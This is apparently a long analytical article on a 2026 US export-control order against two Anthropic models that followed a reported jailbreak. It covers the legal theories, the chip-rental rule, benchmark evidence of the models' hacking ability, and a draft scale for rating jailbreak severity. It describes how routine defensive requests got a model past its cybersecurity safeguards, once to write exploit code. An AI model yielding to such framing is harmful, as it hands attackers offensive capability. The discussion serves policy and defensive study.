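The opinions don't settle whether export law covers access to a hosted model. Each one addressed a particular set of facts, and in 2014 BIS was not considering software that could write an attack for its user. They are also BIS's own interpretations, which it can change. But Mayer Brown found all three still on BIS's website at the end of June. Companies across the industry relied on them, so a confidential letter to one developer is a strange way for BIS to abandon them.

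The rules for ordinary software also count against the government. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Under BIS's definition, giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that if giving someone object code does not count as a release, letting them question a model should not either. The comparison helps less with customers abroad, because the exclusion does not apply when a company sends object code out of the country, though customers of a hosted model don't receive its object code.

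Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on section 734.7, which excludes published software from the EAR. This argument looks weaker, because many people could use Fable 5 but none could obtain a copy, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's better argument that customers never receive the model, since it is hard to say that a company has published a model to people who never receive it. The exception suits open-weight models much better, so export law is most lenient towards the models that nobody can withdraw.

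### Dangerous answers and copied abilities

Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology covers information needed to develop or use other controlled items, including some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a foreign customer gets Fable 5 to write out how to build such a tool, Anthropic has certainly sent information to that customer, so the government would not have to show that using a model releases the model itself. A jailbreak could therefore matter in export law, because the safeguards determine which answers users receive.

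Export law does not cover everything the model produces. Most answers, such as a recipe or a draft contract, are not information for building a cyberweapon. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, without naming any type of answer or any controlled item the answers might relate to. Harvard Law Review adds that answers the model has not yet written are, at most, potential access. As Rozenshtein says, the government would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the controlled answers. That could justify a short suspension if an attacker could easily get many such answers, but the few minor flaws Anthropic described would fall far short of that.

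The government could also point to distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by using it, giving them access might amount to handing over the technology. According to VOA, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

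Distillation does not reveal the weights or the source code, and it copies only part of what the model can do. It also requires a very large number of questions. The distillation argument could therefore support limits on heavy use, or a ban on particular companies that have tried it, but an engineer in Toronto who asks for help with a few bugs is not copying the model. The argument also has little to do with jailbreaks, because a developer can distil a model's ordinary, permitted answers.

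If a court accepted the government's broadest theory, the ruling would affect far more than two models. Mayer Brown warns that any company whose foreign customers use AI through the cloud, or whose foreign staff maintain AI systems, might need licences. The firm also says a narrower reading is possible, in which BIS was concerned only with these two models' offensive abilities.

### The Remote Access Security Act

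Congress has considered directly giving BIS the power to control remote access. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add "remote access" to the Export Control Reform Act as a separate activity, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

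The Remote Access Security Act is awkward for the government because the bill would be largely unnecessary if remote use were already an export. Its Senate sponsors noted that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law.

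This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and one chamber's vote does not change the law. The sponsors were also thinking mainly of Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, not of people using an American chatbot.

The House bill would probably fill most of the gap if it became law. Weights are an item with a physical location, and the bill's definition would cover a foreign person in New York who uses a server in Oregon. The definition isn't limited to particular countries. BIS would have to keep congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval. The Senate version is narrower. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises that version's definition of cloud infrastructure services and recommends a broader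 one.

The Senate had not passed either version as of 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale. If it does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and other possible powers

BIS could instead have used its public control list, which gives each type of controlled item a classification number. The list did have an entry for model weights, created by the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Commentators disagree about when that rule ended, but the dates are clear:

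- **13 January 2025:** BIS released the rule, which took effect the same day but did not require compliance until 15 May. Its new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and excluded published weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). BIS believed that no existing model met the test.
- **13 May 2025:** BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains despite its title.
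- **31 May 2026:** In BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the bureau still described its position as non-enforcement.
- **19 November 2026:** A new rule formally rescinded the old one and removed entry 4E091, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, and Harvard Law Review says that BIS rescinded it in May 2025. Both dates are too early, because the entry for model weights was still in the regulations on the day of Lutnick's letter. BIS could in principle have announced that it would begin enforcing that entry. This would have given the department a firmer basis for controlling the weights if the two models met the computing threshold, but a customer's question to a model would still not have been an export.

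The same is true of 0Y521, the control list's temporary category for items that BIS has not yet permanently classified. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control there once it identifies which technical features of a model cause concern. This would be much better than a private letter because every developer would know the threshold. BIS would still need to explain why remote use counts as an export.

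The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers services more easily. It lets the President restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, and the Treasury has used it to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But the Treasury has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter. According to the Harvard Law Review, an existing emergency order on information technology is also a poor fit, because it was designed for imports and requires officials to determine which countries or persons are foreign adversaries.

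The Berman Amendment also prevents the President from using the emergency powers to restrict "informational materials". A similar limit applies to one of Lutnick's two grounds, the emerging-technology provision in section 4817, which forbids the Secretary to control any technology "described in section 1702(b)", where the Berman Amendment appears. Harvard Law Review describes the EAR as lacking this limit, which is not quite right for that ground. If a model or its answers counted as informational materials, Lutnick could not have relied on section 4817, although he might still have been able to use the military-intelligence rule.

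### Free speech

It is uncertain whether a model's answers are informational materials. Congress wrote the exemption to protect things like books and films. An essay by Fable 5 is at least similar to these, but working attack code is more like a tool. In addition, the Treasury's exemption is for materials that already exist, whereas a model writes its answer only when somebody asks. A court might well protect some answers and not others, which would be another reason to control particular outputs rather than ban the whole model.

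Anthropic could have made a different constitutional argument, that the government was punishing it for its opinions. It won on this ground in August against the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Judge Rita Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model. The government was expected to contest the decision.

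The ruling does not show that the Commerce Department had the same motive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and his comments would have helped the company's case. But Commerce was a different department, could cite a specific safety report, and lifted the controls after less than three weeks of talks. Anthropic would have needed evidence that Lutnick used the jailbreak as a pretext, and it never brought such a claim.

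### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June (No. 1:26-cv-02225). It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary order to stop enforcement during the case. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act, and had breached the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials.

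To bring such a case, a plaintiff needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Legion had a fairly good argument for standing. It had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its product on the model. Its developers included Canadians working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), so the order covered them directly. The government could have replied that Legion's American staff lost access because Anthropic chose to switch the models off for everyone, but that argument would hardly have applied to the Canadians.

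The procedural claim looked harder to win. Section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's usual provisions on judicial review, so Legion would probably have had to show that Lutnick had gone beyond what Congress authorised or violated the Constitution.

The court never reached these questions. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order. Anthropic was not a party to the suit and had chosen to negotiate. HSF Kramer thinks other companies may also get faster results by negotiating than by suing. If they negotiate, BIS could send more letters of this kind without a court deciding whether they are lawful.

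### The November rule on computing power

In November 2026, BIS dealt with another form of remote access in a much more conventional way. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. BIS published an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November, requiring licences for chips that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. The differences from Lutnick's letter are considerable:

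| | June letter | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Private letter to one developer | Public rule for chip suppliers and data centres |
| Controlled items | Two AI models | Advanced chips, servers and related technology |
| Restricted users | Every foreign person | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another listed country |
| Threshold | None | More than 12 million units of total processing performance |
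| Public comment | None | 60 days after publication |
| Time to comply | 90 minutes, reportedly set by phone before the letter, which took effect at once | 90 days for data centres already serving restricted companies |

The threshold is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Companies can therefore calculate whether the rule applies to them. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend products, services or content.

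BIS also has a better legal argument here, because a chip in Malaysia has physically left the United States. The licence requirement applies to the chip and what its owner does with it. If a foreign data centre later starts using its chips for a restricted customer, BIS treats the change as a transfer within that country. WilmerHale still questions whether BIS may control the service of providing computing power without a new statute. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is scornful of BIS's further position that its rules had prohibited such rentals since 2023. Under that position, many companies that thought they were complying would have been in violation.

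Under the new section 744.24, BIS can still tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence because of the risk that chips will be put to a restricted data-centre use (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule applies when a data centre uses the chips to train or supply models for restricted companies. A large service in Malaysia that runs a model for Chinese companies could therefore need a licence. But the rule depends on exported hardware, so it does not cover a foreign customer who queries a model running on chips that never left the United States.

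## When is a jailbreak serious enough to justify cutting off a model?

Cutting off a model is easiest to justify when a jailbreak gives attackers a dangerous ability they can't get elsewhere, works on many kinds of target, and leaves the developer no quick way to block it. On the public evidence, the jailbreak in the Amazon report fell well short of this. But governments and developers have not agreed on a threshold. In June, officials asked what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic asked what this particular failure gave an attacker.

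### Capability or uplift?

David Sacks defended the order with a capability test, under which officials judge a jailbreak by the worst things the underlying model can do. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* describes the government's concern that the models' hacking abilities would be available "to people who shouldn't have them". According to Coinlive, Sacks also said Anthropic itself had called Mythos a "cyber weapon" that needed regulation. The NSA's advice that someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards fits the same test. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026) mentions no finding by the NSA about how much the flaws in Amazon's report mattered.

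There is a good case for this test. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos-level abilities. Officials also see only reported jailbreaks, and a criminal group or foreign intelligence service that found a better one would keep it secret. By the time anyone confirmed a universal jailbreak, attackers might have been using it for weeks.

A narrow failure may also be early evidence of a wider one. AISI's testers had needed only about two days to get from single questions to multi-step tasks, and it was still unclear how well Amazon's technique would work on harder targets.

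One more narrow jailbreak was weak evidence that the safeguards were worse than everyone thought, because AISI and paid outside testers had already found some and Anthropic had said at launch that there would be more. The better reason for concern was how little effort it took. The researchers succeeded within days of the release and without elaborate prompting. If the NSA found that the technique also worked on difficult targets, that would be a much stronger reason, but the agency has published no such finding.

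Anthropic used an uplift test, which compares what an attacker can do with the jailbreak and without it. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that every jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either harmless answers or minor findings with "no Mythos-specific uplift". The main argument for this test is that if attackers can quickly get the same result from another model, cutting off this one burdens everyone else without reducing the danger. Officials can also check uplift by giving the same task to weaker models, as Anthropic later did, whereas a prediction about a jailbreak that doesn't exist yet is hard to check.

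An uplift test covers only the requests the finder happened to try. Even if the jailbreak provided very little uplift on those, the developer would still want to know whether the same technique works on more dangerous requests.

Anthropic added that applying the government's standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Every current model does have some narrow jailbreak, as this argument assumes. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a mathematical proof, published in June by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the Commerce Department's own standards institute, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt.

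Whether all releases would stop depends on the standard. Administration officials said only Mythos was capable enough to worry them. A rule covering only models of that class would have stopped very few releases in June, so Anthropic overstated the immediate effect. Over a longer period, the company is closer to right, because competitors reach the same level within months.

If every model has a narrow jailbreak, officials learn almost nothing from finding one, and the narrower rule amounts to a ban on releasing Mythos-class models to the public. A government might reasonably want such a ban, but it should then announce it before the release instead of waiting for an inevitable jailbreak.

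### How dangerous are Mythos-class models?

The capability test is only as reliable as the evidence about the underlying model, and most of that evidence concerns Mythos Preview, the version from April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* first used capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

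These tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI's test networks were easier to attack than many real ones. They had no staff trying to stop the attack and few of the usual defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also given it access to the network at the start. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business systems by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*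 argues more generally that safe tests can't fully reproduce classified networks or real crises, so evaluators should publish the limits of their results along with the scores.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of how well a model builds exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview. On one test of complete attacks, it succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8.

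Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. It found that 21 notable organisations published 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic's programme for defenders offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so these organisations may have found more simply because they searched more. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

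In the June case, Amazon's researchers mostly got Fable 5 to find flaws, where its lead over rival models is least clear. Its lead is largest in building exploits, and the report contained only one simple example of that. A jailbreak that reliably got Fable 5 to build difficult exploits would have been far more serious, even if it worked on only a few targets.

Such a jailbreak could also help people with few security skills. In its technical account of Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Anthropic is describing its own product, but AISI's results make the account believable. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) urged policymakers to treat the model, and the speed of progress behind it, as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

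Senator Mark Warner made the most alarming claim at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, the day before the order. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and named General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, as his source. SC Media's *Senate testimony alleges AI model breached NSA systems in hours* went further by connecting the break-in to the Fable 5 jailbreak.

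Later reports support a much weaker claim. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together, and that it had found certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model had been able to exploit them in that time (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that taking the words literally would be a mistake and that he should have added caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The NSA declined to comment.

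Even the weaker version is a good reason to worry about Mythos. But the agencies were authorised testers using Mythos itself, so their results are not evidence of how easily an outsider could get past Fable 5's safeguards.

### What defenders lose

Many security researchers thought withdrawing the models was itself a security risk. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the open letter against the controls. It had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research".

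Writing for Luta Security, Katie Moussouris explained that defenders need a model to fix the bugs in a file, explain why each fix matters, and write tests to confirm that it works. In her view, the prompts in the Amazon report worked because they were requests of this kind, and no developer can remove the ability to answer them without making the model worse at repairing software. She compared the order with a mistake made in 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to their control list in terms so broad that they also covered sharing information about flaws and attacks. Moussouris was one of the American experts who spent years renegotiating those terms.

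Stamos also argued in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5 was less dangerous than officials believed. He distinguished a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real, from a full attack. He said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a chain of attacks that runs by itself, and that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and ask for every security bug. This fairly describes Fable 5 with its safeguards working, but it doesn't answer the government's worry, because the two models differ only in those safeguards.

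The defenders' case also contains a tension. The signatories wrote that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but also that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. If other models are nearly as good, defenders lose little by switching, and if Mythos is much better, attackers would gain from it as well. The two claims are consistent only if they are about different tasks. Other models could easily do the simple tasks in Amazon's report, while Mythos saves defenders time on harder work, for instance by raising fewer false alarms.

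On that reading, the order harmed defenders mainly by withdrawing Mythos 5. Fable 5 already refused so much security work that, according to the letter, its guardrails were a "source of humor" among professionals on launch day. Yet the reported jailbreak was a failure of Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5 had gone only to organisations Anthropic had selected. There was therefore less reason to cut off Mythos 5 than Fable 5, and doing so harmed defenders more. Lutnick's decision to restore Mythos 5 first, to approved institutions, is consistent with this.

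Defenders were still being harmed after the controls ended. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that the new classifier sends ordinary coding and debugging work to the weaker Opus 4.8, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. This harm results from both the order and the fix. A government that demands a repair for every minor jailbreak will usually get a stricter classifier, which defenders will have to work with.

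### What Fable 5's safeguards block

A jailbreak's severity depends partly on which blocked behaviour it allows. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The list has four categories, two of them for "dual use" work, which helps both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
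| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removing stolen data | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
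| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow it, though some requests get blocked by mistake |

Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. Some still have honest uses, since security teams regularly practise evading their own defences, but Anthropic blocks them because they are so common in real attacks. High-risk dual uses can be legitimate or harmful, depending on who is asking and whether they have permission. A tester hired by a company to break into its network may send the model the same request as a criminal, and a classifier that has only the text can't reliably tell them apart.

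The safety margin overlaps heavily with low-risk dual use, so a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests that Anthropic would have liked to allow. Anthropic said on 30 June that every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then was of this minor type. It rates a narrow jailbreak that reaches one truly harmful behaviour as low to moderate in severity.

The more harmless requests a developer blocks as a safety margin, the more harmless jailbreaks people can find, and the press can report each one as a failure of the model's safeguards. A developer with a narrower margin would have fewer jailbreaks of this kind even though its model might be more dangerous, so counting jailbreaks is a poor way to compare models.

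The Amazon report spans several risk categories. Repairing known flaws is benign, and finding flaws that other models can also find is low-risk. But writing exploits is on Anthropic's high-risk list, and in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic describes the whole episode as a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. That is plausible, since the exploit was simple enough for even Anthropic's smallest model to reproduce, but by the wording of the list, at least one answer fell in a category Fable 5 should have refused.

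### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

With the same list, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. There was no agreed way to rate jailbreaks, although software companies have had one for vulnerabilities for many years. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

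An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is the uplift over existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out what works.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
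- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

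Capability gain, which concerns knowledge of hacking, is easy to confuse with ease of weaponisation, which concerns knowledge of how to prompt a model. A jailbreak might require a very skilled prompter yet provide nothing beyond what a free scanner does, or it might be simple to use and produce work that impresses experts.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. If capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the assessor may raise the calculated level but never lower it. For example, the assessor may raise it if the jailbreak produces a single very dangerous output (such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software), if the developer cannot fix the jailbreak soon, or if combining it with other unfixed jailbreaks makes the overall risk materially worse.

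That last reason partly accommodates the government's argument about early evidence. An assessor could decide that several narrow jailbreaks together show that the safeguards are failing, and raise the level. But this depends on the assessor's judgement, and it is unclear whether anyone may raise the level of a jailbreak whose scoring stopped at zero.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, which is a free logging component used in many Java programs. Attackers could make a program run their commands by getting it to log specially written text. The flaw became public in December 2021 and received the highest possible severity rating, as CodeAnt AI notes.

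In two of Anthropic's examples, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model in December 2021 and gets it to find the Log4Shell flaw, which no other tool can do then. The attacker gains a secret way into systems all over the world, so the jailbreak is rated severe. In a third example, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw, and only the baseline has changed. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

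Log4Shell's zero today means only that the attacker did not need the jailbreak. An attacker can still do a lot of damage with the flaw. MITRE's *Log4Shell and Endemic Vulnerabilities in Open Source Libraries* (2022) describes it as the kind of flaw that survives for years after the fix, because companies often don't know which of their products contain the faulty component.

The example also shows that the scale can give the wrong score when an assessor looks only at the model's output. A present-day model may know Log4Shell from its training data, in which case finding it takes little skill. But if a model worked out the flaw by studying the code, it could probably find similar flaws that nobody knows about, which would be a serious capability gain. Judging by the output alone, the assessor would give a zero in both cases. To use the scale properly, the assessor has to try the jailbreak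 on new and harder targets before deciding that it adds nothing.

### Scoring the Amazon report

Anthropic gave no CJS score for the Amazon report when it announced the scale, so any score is only an illustration. If weaker models could do everything in the report, as Anthropic found when it tested them, the capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Suppose another assessor gives it a 1 for capability gain, perhaps because Fable 5 saved a beginner some time, so the other axes now count. The technique worked on several flaws in more than one program, so breadth is above zero. Ease of weaponisation is probably in the middle, because the initial request was simple but the researchers needed several manual steps to produce their scripts. Discoverability is the hardest to judge. Amazon reported the technique privately, which suggests a zero, but the request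 was so ordinary that other people could easily have found it by accident. After Moussouris described it publicly, discoverability deserved a score close to the maximum.

The total could then rise to a low or medium level within days, even though neither the model nor the technique had changed. So a disagreement over a single point for capability gain can decide whether the jailbreak gets a severity level at all. In June, the two sides disagreed about this.

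Neither score would have supported the order by itself. A medium score would be a reason to fix the jailbreak promptly. The government would have needed, to justify a top score, evidence that the technique enabled Mythos-level exploit building or that a hostile group was already using it to do harm.

### Problems with the scale

The companies drafting the scale have an interest in low scores. Anthropic wrote it just after losing two products over a jailbreak that it considered trivial and that would probably score zero on the scale. Amazon found the jailbreak, but it is also Anthropic's investor and reseller. The newsletter Resilient Cyber warns that people will doubt a framework owned by the companies it evaluates, and suggests moving it to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance. The newsletter's author also discloses an interest, as a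 founding member of OWASP's project to score AI vulnerabilities.

The ban on lowering a score offers some protection, because a developer can't argue a high total down afterwards. But the ban doesn't apply until someone has scored capability gain, and the developer usually has the best access to the model and benefits most from a score of zero. An independent tester such as CAISI or AISI could score capability gain instead.

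The moving baseline is harder to fix. Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense for a single decision, since withdrawing a model does little good if its abilities are available everywhere. But as rival models improve, the same jailbreak gets a lower score, even if attackers as a whole are becoming more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that thresholds for extreme cyber risk are difficult to set because an ability that is advanced today may be commonplace later.

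Comparing each model with the others can also hide a shared problem. Suppose attackers can jailbreak two companies' models and get the same dangerous exploit from each. If the baseline includes what they can get from the other model, both jailbreaks score zero, even though attackers could no longer get the exploit if both companies fixed their safeguards. Zero is the right score for a government deciding whether to cut off just one of the models, but the wrong one for deciding whether the industry has a problem.

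Adding the axis scores together looks questionable at first, because a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis. Few security teams would treat the two alike, since the first gives expert-level help with a single target to someone who has kept the technique secret, while the second gives slight help with a few tasks to people who can find it fairly easily.

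Adding points has a mathematical defence. A jailbreak does the most damage when it is powerful, broad, easy and available all at once, so risk behaves more like a product than a sum. If each point on an axis multiplies the risk by a fixed amount, then adding points is the same as multiplying risks, because log(*a* × *b*) = log *a* + log *b*. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit", which suggests it had something like this in mind. This also explains the special rule for capability gain. If a jailbreak gives no uplift, the whole product should be zero, and no sum of points can do that, so the scoring has to stop.

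The defence works only if a point on each axis adds roughly the same risk. Anthropic has given no evidence that one more point of discoverability raises the risk as much as one more point of capability gain. The axes may also overlap, since a technique that is easy to use is often easy to find.

### Lessons from software scores

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as a precedent. Vendors, security teams and regulators have used it for nearly two decades to rate software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Its standard base score describes the flaw itself, so Log4Shell keeps its maximum rating even though every scanner can find it. A CJS level instead describes what a jailbreak adds at a particular time, so it means little without a date and can mislead when it is old.

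Resilient Cyber draws mainly on how people misused CVSS. Many organisations, including the US government, set repair deadlines by the score alone. But a severe flaw may be in a system that nobody can reach, and attackers may ignore it while exploiting a milder one every day. The newsletter cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Security teams now also use tools such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

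The CJS scale avoids part of this problem because two of its axes, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, concern how soon an attack might happen. But it has no axis for where the model is running. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

Other groups have tried to score AI flaws. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, then at version 0.8, covers problems such as poisoned training data as well as jailbreaks. 0DIN, which pays researchers for successful jailbreaks, rates their severity from 0 to 10, according to its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. A regulator could easily end up with several incompatible scores for one jailbreak.

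The US cyberdefence agency, CISA, eventually stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. It switched to Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which helps an organisation decide what to do instead of giving it a single number. The CJS scale has no equivalent step for governments. Anthropic complained in June that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act", but its draft does not specify at which level they should act or what they should do.

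To decide whether to cut off a model, officials would need to know not only how serious the jailbreak is but also how quickly the developer can block it, whether anyone is using it, whether attackers could switch to another model, and how much defenders would lose while the model is unavailable. Sacks himself said that the June problem, "while serious, should be easily resolved", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. For a problem like that, setting a deadline for the fix would normally be enough, unless attackers could do great damage before then. Warner told CyberScoop that limits on exporting frontier models may sometimes be warranted, but only through a transparent process with "clear rules and consistent standards".

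Anthropic's example of the most severe class of jailbreak is one that someone is using to cause devastating harm to power grids or banks. In that case, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it does not promise to switch the model off.

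## How should developers receive, fix and disclose reported jailbreaks?

Developers should handle a reported jailbreak much as software companies handle a reported vulnerability. They should accept the report privately, check it, fix the problem, and let the finder publish after an agreed time. AI developers have adopted only parts of this practice. Some of the difficulty is technical, since a developer can rarely fix a jailbreak completely and the same jailbreak may work on competitors' models. But in August 2026 several leading developers still had no proper channel for receiving jailbreak reports, which is much easier to fix.

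### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Someone who immediately publishes a software vulnerability warns users but also helps attackers. If they tell only the software maker, the company may do nothing for years. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes after an agreed time, usually once a patch is ready. Without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret by never fixing it.

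Two international standards describe the company's part. ISO/IEC 29147 covers its dealings with outsiders, mainly receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work in between, which includes confirming the flaw, deciding how urgent it is and developing a fix. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Amazon report for Anthropic, co-wrote both standards.

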